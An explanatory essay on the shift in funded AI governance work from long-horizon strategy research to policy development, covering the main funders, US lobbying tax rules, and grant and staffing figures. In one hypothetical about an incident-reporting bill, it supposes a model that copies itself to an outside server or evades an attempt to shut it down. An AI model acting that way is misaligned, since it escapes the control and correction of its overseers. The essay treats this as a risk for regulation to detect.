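# The shift of funded AI governance work from long-horizon research to policy development

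## Kinds of AI governance work and who pays for them

Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, defines AI governance in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* as the norms, policies, laws, politics and institutions that shape how artificial intelligence affects society. The definition includes the work of companies and other private bodies as well as governments. Philanthropists began to finance AI governance work around 2015, when few policymakers were interested, and much of it was research into how very advanced AI might arrive and what governance should then try to achieve. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, governments began asking for proposals, and more of the funded work turned to drafting legislation, contributing to technical standards and helping public agencies. Some people in the field think this shift was right, some think it left the older research neglected, and others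 complain that it did not extend to the political persuasion needed to pass laws.

The funders' main concern is transformative AI. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, introduced the term for grantmaking purposes. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines it as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Software that put most translators out of work would not qualify. The definition concerns only effects, so a system could meet it without resembling a human mind. His colleague Muehlhauser reported in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most people who came to the definition without knowing the funder's other work misunderstood it.

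### From strategy to implementation

In 2022 the researcher Sam Clarke arranged AI governance work on a spectrum from foundational to applied. Strategy research, at the foundational end, looks for high-level goals that would clearly improve the odds of a good outcome from advanced AI. Tactics research looks for plans to achieve those goals. Policy development turns the plans into recommendations that policymakers can use, and advocacy tries to get the recommendations adopted. Implementation is the work of the civil servants or company staff who put them into practice. Clarke left field-building (fellowships, courses, research agendas) off the spectrum because it supplies people to all of these activities.

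Strategy research can address narrow questions, such as how much a language model improves when its developer makes it larger. The answer affects estimates of when transformative AI might arrive, and therefore which goals make sense now. Strategy research is part of what some authors call foundational research and others call long-horizon research, meaning research on the arrival of transformative AI and the aims of governance that is not tied to a pending decision.

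To see how the stages connect, suppose some people in the field wonder whether AI companies should have to report serious incidents to the government.

The strategic question is how an AI disaster would unfold. If a dangerous system would cause smaller failures first, a government that hears of them has time to act, and a reporting law is worth considerable political effort. But if the first serious failure would leave no chance to recover, reporting would help very little, and the effort would be better directed at something else, such as controlling who may train the largest models. A researcher might study how other technologies failed and what is known about misbehaviour in AI systems, and conclude, probably without much confidence, that early warning is worth pursuing.

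That conclusion does not settle how incidents should be reported. The law could require companies to file reports with a regulator. Employees could instead report in confidence to a body with no power to punish, or a university could collect press accounts in a public database. A legal duty covers companies that would not report voluntarily, but it also gives them a reason to consult a lawyer before anyone makes a written record. Confidential reports may be franker, but they come only from people who choose to make them. The database can be compiled without anyone's consent, but it omits incidents the press never heard about. Tactics research compares these options, perhaps with evidence from the rules under which drug makers report side effects, and in this case recommends a legal duty to report the worst incidents.

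People working on policy development then have to write the text of a bill. The bill must specify which companies it covers, whether the theft of a model counts as an incident or only an injury to a person does, how many days a company has to report, which agency receives the report, and whether a journalist can obtain it afterwards. If the duty to report applies only to AI systems that a company has "deployed", the law doesn't cover failures during internal testing, which may be where the most capable systems first go wrong.

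Advocates take the bill to legislators to find a sponsor and then a majority, and they have to judge who should ask and when. A trade association may object that companies already report security breaches to another agency. The advocates might agree to a single form for both purposes, and the drafters would then have to revise the bill.

Once the bill is law, the agency needs a reporting form, a secure way to submit it, a rule for ranking reports by severity, and somebody on duty at the weekend. An outside group can help by lending the agency an engineer or testing the form with companies. This is agency support, meaning advice, technical work or staff supplied to the public bodies that make or apply AI policy.

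| Stage | Product in the example | Main users |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy research | A paper arguing that governments need early warning of AI failures | Funders and other researchers |
| Tactics research | A comparison of reporting mechanisms, with a recommendation | Policy specialists in think tanks and ministries |
| Policy development | A draft bill with an explanation of each clause | Legislators' staff and committee lawyers |
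| Advocacy | A sponsor, a coalition and enough votes | Legislators, who need political support for the bill |
| Implementation | A reporting form and rules for handling what arrives | Agency analysts and company compliance staff |

Applied work also informs foundational work. If the agency's analysts get more trivial reports than they can handle, the bill's definition of an incident needs revising. The reports are also evidence on the original strategic question of whether small failures come before larger ones.

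Actual funding categories do not follow the stages. Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until late 2025, issued a *Request for Proposals* for AI governance projects that closed on 25 January 2026. The call placed protocols for incident reporting under the policies of AI companies, but listed an incident-tracking database among "other projects". It described policy development as developing and vetting government proposals in enough detail for policymakers to debate and implement them, which is close to Clarke's meaning.

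### Kind of work and distance of the risk

Both researchers and legislators can work on either present harms or distant risks. The invented bill could require a company to report any model that copies itself to an outside server or evades an attempt to shut it down, and this might be meant mainly to warn of systems far more capable than today's. A sociologist who studies how hiring software treats disabled applicants is studying a harm that is happening now, and may have no bill in view. People can easily assume that researchers worry about distant dangers and legislators deal with present ones, probably because so much of the early research concerned AI that did not yet exist.

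Coefficient Giving's call for proposals covered six subject areas, ranging from "strategic analysis and threat modeling" to law and policy development. Proposals in every area had to bear on catastrophic risks from AI, which the funder thought could arise within, for example, 15 years. Under such a rule, a funder can move a grant from forecasting to bill drafting and still address the same risks. A rise in policy work is therefore not, by itself, evidence that donors have lost interest in transformative AI.

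### The main funders

Coefficient Giving is the largest funder by a wide margin. Much of the money it recommends comes from Good Ventures, the philanthropic organisation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Through the 2026 call, it also offered strong applications to more than 20 other philanthropists. It gives mostly to groups with a track record and sets a higher bar for unrestricted support than for project support. A first grant is typically $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, and in the call it directed smaller projects to other funders first. Coefficient Giving concentrates on worst cases deliberately. Its *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* argues that philanthropy should go where markets fail, and that companies have comparatively weak commercial incentives to invest in AI safety.

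When the call closed, Coefficient Giving announced that its staff would spend less time on open applications of this kind and more on finding and filling gaps themselves. This change probably makes the field more dependent on a few grantmakers' views of where the gaps are.

The other funders are smaller. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed largely by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, relies on a panel of recommenders and has been more willing than most to fund public campaigning. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors on where to give. EA Funds pools donations and has grantmakers distribute them. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* announces a new fund with a full-time team. EA Funds hopes to repeat the growth of its Animal Welfare Fund, which it attributes mainly to a full-time leader and the staff she hired.

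None of the six subject areas in Coefficient Giving's call for proposals was advocacy, although the call allowed exceptional proposals in other areas. Judgements about what works presumably explain part of this omission. Tax law is also a factor, because the largest funder and many of its grantees are American.

### Lobbying under US tax law

US tax law restricts lobbying, which is narrower than advocacy. Chung (2024), in *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*, a guide written for Congress, explains that lobbying means contacting legislators, or urging the public to contact them, to propose, support or oppose federal, state or local legislation. Persuading a company to disclose its incidents voluntarily is therefore advocacy but not lobbying, and most contact with executive agencies is not lobbying either. For example, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis,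 a coalition that asks the Environmental Protection Agency to change its own regulations is not lobbying, but one that asks it to support a bill is. An outside group could help the agency in the incident-reporting example design its form without lobbying, but sending a senator the draft bill with a request to introduce it would normally count as lobbying.

How much an organisation may lobby depends on its legal form. A 501(c)(3) organisation is a charity exempt from income tax under that section of the tax code, and its donors can deduct their gifts. Lobbying may form "no substantial part" of its activities, but the statute does not set a figure. According to Chung, courts consider how important lobbying is to the organisation and how much time it takes, and have accepted lobbying that made up between 5% and 20% of spending.

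Charities other than churches and private foundations can choose a numerical test instead. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, publishes the scale in the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*. A charity may spend on lobbying:

- 20% of its first $500,000 of expenditure on its charitable purposes,
- 15% of the next $500,000,
- 10% of the next $500,000,
- 5% of the rest, up to a total of $1 million.

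A think tank that spends $3 million a year has an allowance of $100,000 + $75,000 + $50,000 + $75,000 = $300,000, or a tenth of its budget. Appeals to the public have a separate limit of a quarter of that sum, here $75,000. The cap restricts large organisations more, since a charity with a budget of $40 million can spend only 2.5% of it on lobbying. Any excess is taxed at 25%, and a charity that normally spends more than one and a half times its limit loses its exemption. Chung cites a 2012 estimate that fewer than 2% of eligible charities had chosen this test.

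A 501(c)(4), or social welfare organisation, may lobby without limit, and the IRS accepts lobbying as its sole activity. Its donors generally get no charitable deduction. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in *Regan v. Taxation With Representation of Washington* (1983), reasoning that Congress had declined to subsidise the group's speech without preventing it. The Court added that a group can use a charity for its other work and a sister organisation for lobbying. The Center for AI Safety, a research charity, has a sister organisation of this kind, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

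Private foundations face the tightest rule on lobbying, which in practice is close to a ban. They are 501(c)(3) charities funded by a few sources, often one family. As Chung explains, a foundation must generally pay a 20% tax on whatever it spends on lobbying, and a manager who knowingly agreed to the spending may owe a further 5%, up to $10,000. If the foundation does not correct the matter in time, it owes a second tax of 100% of the amount spent.

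Foundations can still support charities that lobby. Under the Treasury regulation *Propaganda influencing legislation* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2012), a general grant to a public charity is not taxed as long as the foundation does not earmark it for lobbying, even if the charity later spends it on lobbying. To avoid the tax, a grant for a particular project must not exceed the project's non-lobbying budget. In one of the regulation's examples, a charity budgets $20,000 of a $200,000 project for lobbying. A foundation can give the project $150,000 untaxed, but if it gives the full $200,000, $20,000 of that is a taxable expenditure. These rules cover only grants to public charities. A foundation that gives to a 501(c)(4) must take on "expenditure responsibility", which means monitoring and reporting how the recipient uses the money, and this extra work makes such grants less attractive.

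Nonpartisan analysis is treated differently because it counts as education under tax law, and education is a charitable purpose. Despite the name, the analysis may take a side, but the IRS requires it to present the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to reach their own conclusion. A report on pesticides can call for prompt regulation and still qualify if it sets out the costs and benefits of several policies, but not if it collects only the evidence against pesticides.

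Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a study can endorse a bill pending in the Senate, name the undecided senators on the committee, and still count as analysis. It becomes lobbying if it adds that readers should write to those senators. A report also counts as lobbying if a group prepares it mainly for a campaign and mails it out with a request to contact legislators, unless the group has also distributed it widely without that request.

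A foundation could therefore pay the whole cost of a paper that sets out the incident-reporting law clause by clause, deals fairly with the objections and concludes that Congress should pass it. The people who wrote it could also advise a congressional committee on the bill, because technical advice is exempt when a committee asks for it in writing. A letter from one senator or a phone call from the senator's staff does not qualify. These rules make policy development much easier to fund than the persuasion that follows it. Charities can still lobby, however, and the think tank with a $3 million budget could employ one full-time lobbyist, perhaps two, within its $300,000 limit.

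## Why early funders paid for long-horizon research

Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking in AI governance, explained in 2020 that so much of it went to research because the funder could name very few policies it was confident would help. Intermediate goals are nearer aims, such as a licensing law, that people pursue to improve the eventual outcome of transformative AI. Open Philanthropy had no concrete list of them because its expectations about their effects were still changing too much for a list to be useful.

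### Sign uncertainty

Muehlhauser worried more that a project might succeed and do harm than that it might fail. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe, for example, might reduce the risk of catastrophe, but it might also give an advantage to countries with lower safety standards and less interest in cooperation. Faster AI progress might bring economic growth that makes politics less zero-sum, or it might leave too little time to develop and test safeguards. He called this uncertainty about whether an effect would be good or bad "sign uncertainty", and had met it more often in AI governance than in some of Open Philanthropy's other work, such as grants to engineers trying to make AI systems do what their designers intend.

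He illustrated the cost with a grant of $1 million. Suppose the grant has a 40% chance of creating 100 units of some social benefit and a 60% chance of achieving nothing. Its expected value, which is the sum of each outcome multiplied by its probability, is

0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 0 = 40 units, or one unit for every $25,000.

Now suppose that 20 of those 60 percentage points are really a chance of doing 100 units of harm:

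0.4 × 100 + 0.2 × (−100) + 0.4 × 0 = 20 units, or one unit for every $50,000.

The second grant is still twice as likely to do great good as great harm, but its expected benefit is half as large. Open Philanthropy aims for a minimum expected benefit per dollar, so it may turn down a goal that could do either good or harm, even when the expected effect is positive. If the minimum were one unit of benefit per $40,000, it would make the first grant and reject the second.

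Muehlhauser's figures can also give a rough value for research, though he did not do this calculation and it is only an illustration. If a study could show beforehand whether the grant would do harm, the funder would cancel the grant in the 20% of cases where it would and go ahead in the rest. This would raise the expected value from 20 units to 40, so the study is worth up to 20 units. If the chance of harm were only 5%, the grant would be worth 35 units without the study, which could then add at most 5.

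| Chance of harm (chance of benefit stays at 40%) | Expected units without the study | Expected units with the study | Most the study can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 5% | 35 | 40 | 5 |
| 20% | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| 40% | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 50% | 0, because the funder makes no grant | 40 | 40 |

Long-horizon research is most valuable when a funder can't tell whether a goal is good or bad, and it becomes less valuable as that becomes clearer. So a funder that grows more confident in some policies has a reason to move money from research to those policies, even if it still thinks as highly of the researchers.

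Real studies are sometimes wrong, so the figures in the last column are upper limits. Suppose a study detects half of the harmful cases but also wrongly classifies a tenth of the beneficial ones as harmful. With a 20% chance of harm, acting on its result avoids 10 units of harm and forgoes 4 units of benefit, a net gain of 6. With a 5% chance of harm, it avoids 2.5 units of harm and still forgoes 4 units of benefit, so the funder would do better to ignore the study.

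But one study can inform many grants. If ten grants of $1 million all pursue the same goal, and either all of them would do harm or none would, a perfect study is worth up to 50 units even at a 5% chance of harm. A funder about to spend heavily on a single policy has more reason to check it than one making a single small grant.

### Three bottlenecks

Muehlhauser returned to the problem in 2021, this time for readers familiar with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. Many of them were longtermists, who give great weight to how present actions affect the distant future. He wrote that Open Philanthropy had struggled since about 2015 to find enough good AI governance grants to spend money as fast as it wanted, and he described three bottlenecks.

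Too few longtermists were suited to AI governance work. Muehlhauser estimated that a few thousand people in the world were primarily longtermist, and few of them had the right interests and skills. As far as he knew, the vast majority of the grants had supported people who were not sympathetic to longtermism and might never have heard of it.

A funder can do well by paying people whose motives differ from its own when it can name a goal. Somebody who wants a licensing law to protect consumers may do excellent work on it. But Open Philanthropy lacked strategic clarity, a well-grounded view of which intermediate goals were worth pursuing. Muehlhauser had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with experienced colleagues and found very little agreement, even on whether slower AI progress would make an existential catastrophe less likely. He thought there might be less agreement than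 a few years earlier, perhaps because there were now more experienced people to disagree. His impression was that Open Philanthropy's work on pandemics had less of this problem.

The funder could have commissioned outsiders to study the goals, but it found such projects hard to define. People approach a question differently depending on which outcomes they care about. An economist studying whether AI companies should need a licence might carefully analyse prices and competition but never ask whether the law would change the odds of a catastrophe in 2050.

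### Preparing for an "AI crunch time"

Muehlhauser was one of several people who had spent years looking for strategic clarity, and he wasn't sure they had much more of it than when they started. He did not conclude that most of his readers should become researchers. He advised that anyone who wanted to try should first study widely, talk to experienced people, and work in a government or a leading AI company, ideally both.

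Another option was to build a career that would be useful later. Muehlhauser thought there might be an "AI crunch time", a period of 1 to 20 years when people would make the decisions that most affect how transformative AI turns out. If one came before 2100, he expected it to begin between 2025 and 2060 and last 2 to 15 years. Many of the important decisions would fall to technology and national security officials in the United States, China and a few other places, AI companies with very large computing resources, and perhaps a few chip companies. People who had spent years earning credibility in such institutions could then act on whatever the field had learned.

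Open Philanthropy had a Technology Policy Fellowship for people considering a career in US policy. A fellow who followed Muehlhauser's advice would have arrived in Washington without a particular bill to promote. The early strategy thus prepared for a move into policy, though nobody could predict when it would come. Muehlhauser changed his view in 2023.

### Dafoe's research agenda

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, wrote the research agenda that best represents this period. In a 2017 talk in Boston, he called for urgent research on "AI grand strategy", including how to secure a good future once AI transforms international politics. He later directed the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then part of the University of Oxford. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, he said GovAI had "almost a dozen" people. In *GovAI Annual Report 2018*, he thanked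 its funders, including Open Philanthropy, the Leverhulme Trust and the Future of Life Institute.

The agenda itself, Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, concentrates on extreme risks. Dafoe asked readers to imagine that a leading AI company expects, with a big push, to develop superhuman abilities in strategically important fields within 6 to 24 months. He then grouped the questions that people would need to have answered by that point:

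- The technical landscape covers what AI systems might be able to do, when, and how hard it will be to make them safe.
- AI politics covers how companies, governments and the public will behave, including what might start or end an international race.
- Ideal governance covers the institutions that people would build if they could cooperate.

Dafoe compared the task to building a city, where planners need to know the price and strength of steel, the conflicting motives of developers and residents, and what a good master plan would look like. He declined to rank the questions for the field, but he thought a question was more likely to be important if it directly informed an urgent policy decision. He also wrote that government and company leaders were already asking for policy guidance. Some political demand therefore existed before ChatGPT, even if few policymakers had concrete proposals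 in mind.

In 2020 Dafoe explained that such research could improve important decisions about AI that chief executives, generals or diplomats would later make. It might provide an answer to a question or produce an expert whom the decision-maker trusts. Dafoe guessed that about 80% of the value of AI governance research came from things other than the answers, such as training researchers and giving thoughtful people authority.

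Dafoe's example was the attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and helped the physicist Leo Szilard foresee the danger of an arms race. Yet the negotiations of 1945 and 1946 depended on Soviet and American bargaining, technical details and the personalities of a few officials, which Wells could not have predicted. Dafoe expected that any plan for international control of AI written many years in advance would almost certainly fail, but that the people who had worked on it would be better prepared to write the next one.

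The 80% figure is a guess by the head of a research group, who had an obvious interest in the conclusion. The argument also supports policy development, since people who draft bills gain expertise and contacts too, perhaps faster. Dafoe accepted that the written answers matter more as a problem grows clearer and more urgent, which is a reason to expect policy development to take a larger share over time.

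### A dispute about how much anyone had tried

One reader of Muehlhauser's 2021 advice, who had helped governments make long-term decisions, thought that hardly anyone had studied intermediate goals. The reader had seen good forecasting but almost no lists of plausible goals, scenario planning or tabletop exercises, which are standard tools in other fields that plan decades ahead. Staff at several research groups had told the reader that nobody was doing this work. The work did not seem especially difficult. The reader's own goal was for people with influence over AI to be well equipped to decide when the time came, and one resulting policy was to establish clear lines of responsibility when armed forces buy AI software.

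Muehlhauser agreed that little of this work was under way at any one time, but people had done a fair amount of it in private over the years. It had usually failed to convince anyone who did not already sympathise with its conclusions. Even the goal of making governments better informed about AI lacked general support, partly because some people doubted it would make much difference. The reader was still surprised at the lack of progress and wanted more of the work done in public.

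Muehlhauser's reply is hard to check because outsiders cannot judge private studies. If the studies were poor, better ones might have succeeded. If they were good and still persuaded nobody, the field had less to gain from further research than estimated above, because a study adds no value to a funder's grants unless it changes the funder's decisions.

Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, later distinguished between strategic clarity, consensus and coherence. He defined strategic clarity as a detailed account of the technical and political situation that yields a roadmap for action. A field has strategic consensus when nearly everyone in it shares the same roadmap. Several groups could each have a clear roadmap without the field having consensus. Maas thought this might be acceptable or even preferable, provided that the groups had strategic coherence, meaning that their projects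 did not catastrophically interfere with one another. If one group urged the American government to win a race with China while another tried to arrange a treaty between the two countries, both might have clarity, but they would lack coherence.

The reader had claimed that clarity was within reach, and Muehlhauser answered largely with evidence about consensus. He knew that one could exist without the other, and had written that Open Philanthropy did not need experts to agree before it spent large sums on a goal. He reasonably took the disagreement as a sign that the underlying questions were hard. But a funder who waits for experienced people to agree may wait a long time, and some policies may be worth supporting before they do.

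### Early grants for policy work

Funders were already interested in policy development, as well as research, before ChatGPT appeared. Muehlhauser opened his 2020 account with a success in policy development. As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force that produced a report on the control of Soviet nuclear weapons. Ash Carter, who co-wrote the report, briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar and then stayed to draft legislation with their staff. By 2013 the resulting programme had dismantled or eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. Muehlhauser cited the case only to show how much technology governance can achieve, but it also shows that a foundation-funded study can lead to a law.

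Open Philanthropy listed 37 grants between 2015 and 2020 that it had made at least partly for their effect on AI governance. It roughly estimated that 22 of them devoted more than 90% of their money to governance. Nine of those 22 went to four institutions that work to inform policymakers: the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the RAND Corporation and the Wilson Center.

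By far the largest of these grants, $55 million over five years from January 2019, went to start CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University. Open Philanthropy had few policies to recommend, but its grant page, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, explains that it expected governments to face more frequent demands for action if AI kept improving quickly, and thought good advice would matter whatever form the action took. It also worried that heavy regulation would be premature and perhaps harmful, and that CSET might bring it about by drawing attention to AI. Advising officials reduces the risk of backing the wrong policy but doesn't remove it. CSET also attracted other funding, including $2 million from the Hewlett Foundation in November 2019 for research on AI and cybersecurity (*Georgetown University*).

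The other grants were much smaller. CNAS, a Washington think tank, received $260,000 in August 2017 for Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, to publish and promote his work on technological risk (Open Philanthropy, *Center for a New American Security — Technological Risks and National Security*). Danzig's report, *Technology Roulette*, warned that technological superiority is not the same as security. A renewal of $400,352 followed in 2018 (Open Philanthropy, *Center for a New American Security — Outreach on Technological Risk*). RAND received only a planning grant of $30,751 from Open Philanthropy, for exploratory research on ways to check that AI systems are reliable.

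Good Ventures' *Wilson Center — AI Policy Seminar Series (February 2020)* records $368,440 for the Wilson Center, a policy forum, to continue its seminars on AI, in the hope of making AI policy more prominent in Washington and finding influential thinkers there. Four months later the centre received another $496,540, according to Good Ventures' *Wilson Center — AI Policy Seminar Series (June 2020)*. One contract outside these four institutions came closer to policy development. Open Philanthropy's *WestExec — Report on Assurance in Machine Learning Systems* lists $540,000 for the consulting firm WestExec to produce a report on policy, process and funding for the Defense Department's testing of machine learning systems.

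Most of this money paid for analysis, briefings and training, and little went to drafting particular laws. But grants for policy work were already growing before ChatGPT was released, and CSET alone had secured more than $100 million for 2019 to 2025.

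## How far money and staff moved after ChatGPT

AI governance work could have shifted away from long-horizon research in three ways. Funders could have spent less on that research, or they could have spent more on it but increased policy grants faster, so that its share fell. Experienced researchers could also have left for other jobs even though the research budget did not fall. These changes can happen separately, as some invented figures show.

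| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| All AI governance spending | $20 million | $80 million |
| Spending on long-horizon research | $10 million | $20 million |
| Long-horizon share of the total | 50% | 25% |
| Long-horizon researchers | 50 | 90 |
| Those with at least five years' experience | 20 | 10 |

In this example, funders have doubled their spending on long-horizon research without cutting any grants, yet its share of total spending has halved. The change in share is the growth in long-horizon spending divided by the growth in total spending, here 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5. Long-horizon spending would have had to grow fourfold, like the total, to keep its share. Half of the experienced researchers have also left, which neither spending figure measures.

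The absolute level of strategy research matters most if there is a fairly fixed list of questions, such as how fast AI might improve or whether licensing would help, because one good answer can inform any number of grants. The share matters more if every new policy raises its own questions about long-term effects. Experience matters in either case, because strategy research has few settled methods and a new graduate probably can't replace someone who has worked on it for ten years.

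### Coefficient Giving's new priorities

In a 2025 essay, two of Coefficient Giving's leaders, Alexander Berger and Emily Oehlsen, described how its approach had changed. In its uncertain early years, it had supported academic research, new institutions and training. It gave grantees a lot of freedom and deliberately funded people who disagreed with one another.

By 2025 it had organised its grants around visibility, safeguards and capacity. Visibility means finding out what AI systems can do and where the technology is heading, for example by testing new models for dangerous abilities. Safeguards include technical methods of controlling AI systems as well as company standards and government policies. Capacity means the people and organisations that would have to respond to major developments in AI.

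Long-horizon research still has a place in this scheme. Berger and Oehlsen listed threat modelling (working out how a catastrophe might happen) under visibility, along with forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive and how fast AI will improve around that time. The old training programmes continue under capacity. The main addition is safeguards, where the funder now supports particular policies as well as institutions that might one day recommend policies. The programme is broader than before, so long-horizon research could have received a smaller share of the money without receiving less of it. The essay doesn't give a budget for each heading, so it doesn't show whether that share fell or by how much.

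The call for AI governance proposals offers more detail about what Coefficient Giving wanted to buy. It had six subject areas:

- technical AI governance, such as ways to monitor computing hardware or protect models from theft;
- policy development for governments;
- policies for the companies that build the most capable AI systems;
- international governance;
- law, including liability and antitrust;
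- strategic analysis and threat modelling.

One of the call's six areas was strategic analysis, which is another name for long-horizon research. The call also invited research to improve strategic clarity in any of the other areas. Applicants could propose historical case studies of dangerous technologies or gather expert opinion on a disputed claim about risk.

Other conditions favoured research with a practical use. Coefficient Giving preferred projects with a realistic scope, an identifiable audience and an established institution behind them. It suggested asking whether any likely findings would have concrete implications for strategy or policy. A historian seeking three years to study how states adapt to new technologies could have passed that test, but less easily than a lawyer with a draft liability rule.

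In an earlier version of the call, Coefficient Giving gave seven examples of research it might fund. Two, on trends in computing power and on unexpected abilities in language models, are about the course of AI progress. The other five are about regulation, liability, model testing and the semiconductor industry. The sample is small and informal, but it suggests that the funder expected most of the research to be fairly directly relevant to policy.

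Coefficient Giving had hoped to keep the call open indefinitely, but closed it on 25 January 2026. It still expected its overall AI governance giving to keep growing that year, but people with unusual research questions no longer had a standing call through which to propose them.

The next public invitation, Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, launched later in 2026 and instead looks for founders of new AI safety institutions. It compares these institutions to the certification authorities and accident investigators that make aviation safe. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, a post from the funder's staff, lists some of the gaps they want to fill, including policy development, advising and advocacy in important countries that the field has neglected. Applicants need an organisation to build, which suits some long-horizon researchers but probably not most.

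### The end of the Forecasting Fund

On 25 February 2026, Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund. Strategy research uses forecasts of AI progress, so the decision could look like a withdrawal from long-horizon work.

The fund's purpose was wider than that. According to Coefficient Giving, it supported forecasting platforms, research on methods, tournaments, and projects that encouraged officials and others to use numerical forecasts in important decisions. Its last call for proposals offered about $8–10 million, mostly for AI tools to make forecasts or help people reason. After deciding to close the fund, Coefficient Giving continued to assess the proposals it had received but expected to support fewer than planned.

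Coefficient Giving's forecasting fund became inactive on 30 March. Coefficient Giving still makes what it considers key forecasting grants through other funds, including Navigating Transformative AI, its main fund for AI safety and governance. A researcher estimating when AI will be able to automate scientific work can still apply to the same funder, but those who study forecasting itself, such as how to combine the judgements of many forecasters, have lost a dedicated source of money. Some of their methods would have helped strategy researchers, but the closure is weak evidence of a shift from long-horizon research to policy.

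### Growth in spending

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding" in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

These totals are commitments, and many of the grants last two or three years. A three-year grant of $60 million counts in full in the year the funder approves it, though the recipient may spend only $20 million a year. Annual spending in the field has therefore grown less abruptly than commitments.

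In March 2026, Berger warned in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, because his staff might prioritise creating organisations that could absorb much more money in 2027 and 2028. Within six months, the funder was on course to give almost three times its 2025 total.

Technical AI safety also competed with policy development for this money. Berger reported that grants from the technical AI safety team, which funds research on making AI systems reliable and controllable, rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. If those grants are part of the $168 million and $351 million totals, technical safety's share rose from 27% to 45%, while all other grants rose 59%, from $122 million to $194 million.

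The largest grants of 2026 continued in that direction, including $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for research on aligning AI systems with human intentions, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory. If long-horizon governance research has lost share of the funder's AI budget since 2024, more of that share may have gone to experiments on AI systems than to drafting laws.

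Spending on some kinds of long-horizon research has also increased. Coefficient Giving renewed its support for Epoch AI, which collects data on the pace of AI progress, with $68 million over three years. It reported that this is more than double what it gave Epoch over the previous four years. Its average annual support has therefore risen from less than $8.5 million to about $22.7 million, at least about 2.7 times as much.

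Only part of this work is long-horizon research. Epoch's data also help journalists and officials who want to know what AI can do now, and the group is using some of the money to expand its work on testing models and on the economics of AI. But the speed of AI progress is central to any estimate of when transformative AI will arrive. Even if only a quarter of the grant supports long-horizon research, that is more than $5 million a year.

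A second example lies outside the AI governance programme, so a count of AI governance grants alone would miss it. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a call in which Coefficient Giving expected to award $10–30 million for research on global health and wellbeing in a world that AI has transformed. Topics included how global health funders should change their priorities and how low- and middle-income countries could adapt if AI disrupted their labour markets. The call excluded projects to build AI tools for particular health problems. Some of the research it sought is policy work, but much of it concerns a future world and is not tied to a pending decision.

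Absolute spending on long-horizon research has probably risen, at least at the largest funder. But the evidence is a few large awards, and neither the Epoch grant nor the global health call is entirely for long-horizon research.

### Why the share is hard to calculate

Coefficient Giving's published totals give neither its overall spending on AI governance nor the part that pays for long-horizon research, so the share can't be calculated from them. The label "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding" doesn't mention governance, and it is unclear how much governance spending the totals include. The Epoch renewal makes this less clear, because one of the two grantmakers who recommended it, Muehlhauser, is from the governance side.

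Someone could classify the grants one by one, though it would be a large task. Coefficient Giving's *Navigating Transformative AI* reports more than 570 grants, compared with the 37 on the list for 2015 to 2020. General support grants would be the hardest to classify, because the recipient decides how to use the money.

One example is the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank that works on AI policy and standards, the governance of computing power, and international agreements. Open Philanthropy gave it $11.5 million over two years, following an earlier grant in April 2024, according to Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)*, a database entry that reproduces the funder's description. The newer grant could pay for staff to spend one month on the long-term effects of a treaty between the United States and China and the next on comments about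 a draft technical standard.

Smaller grants are also hard to classify. Open Philanthropy gave $3 million over two years to the Center for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that does policy research, runs education programs and promotes AI as a political issue. It also gave the Tony Blair Institute, a policy institute in London, $636,000 over two years for papers, roundtables and policy briefings on AI governance. Someone classifying the Tony Blair Institute grant could count all of it as policy work, or could read the papers first and count some of them as long-horizon research. Two careful people might well choose differently, and their choice would affect the share of funding counted as policy work.

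The size of individual policy grants is also a poor measure of the shift. Open Philanthropy gave CSET $11 million a year from 2019, well before ChatGPT. The grant to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy is roughly half that, at about $5.8 million a year. Policy funding seems to have grown more through the number of organisations receiving substantial sums than through the size of the largest grant.

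### GovAI's growth and its research

GovAI left the University of Oxford in 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared, and has relied heavily on Open Philanthropy for funding. Its *Annual Report 2023* (2024), *Annual Report 2024* (2025) and *Annual Report 2025* (2026) record its growth since then.

| Year | Expenses | Full-time staff at the end of the year | Three-month fellows | Applications for fellowships |
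|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $3.9 million | about 20 | 24 | 670 |
| 2024 | $6.07 million | 30 | 36 | 9,700 |
| 2025 | $11.9 million | 40 | 81 | 18,000 |

The staff figures include visiting researchers on one-year contracts, and the director's introduction to the 2025 report gives 74 fellows instead of 81. GovAI spent three times as much in 2025 as in 2023. Its expenses almost doubled in 2025, while its research team grew by 55%, from 11 people to 17. About a fifth of that year's spending went on facilities and equipment, including fitting out a new office in London.

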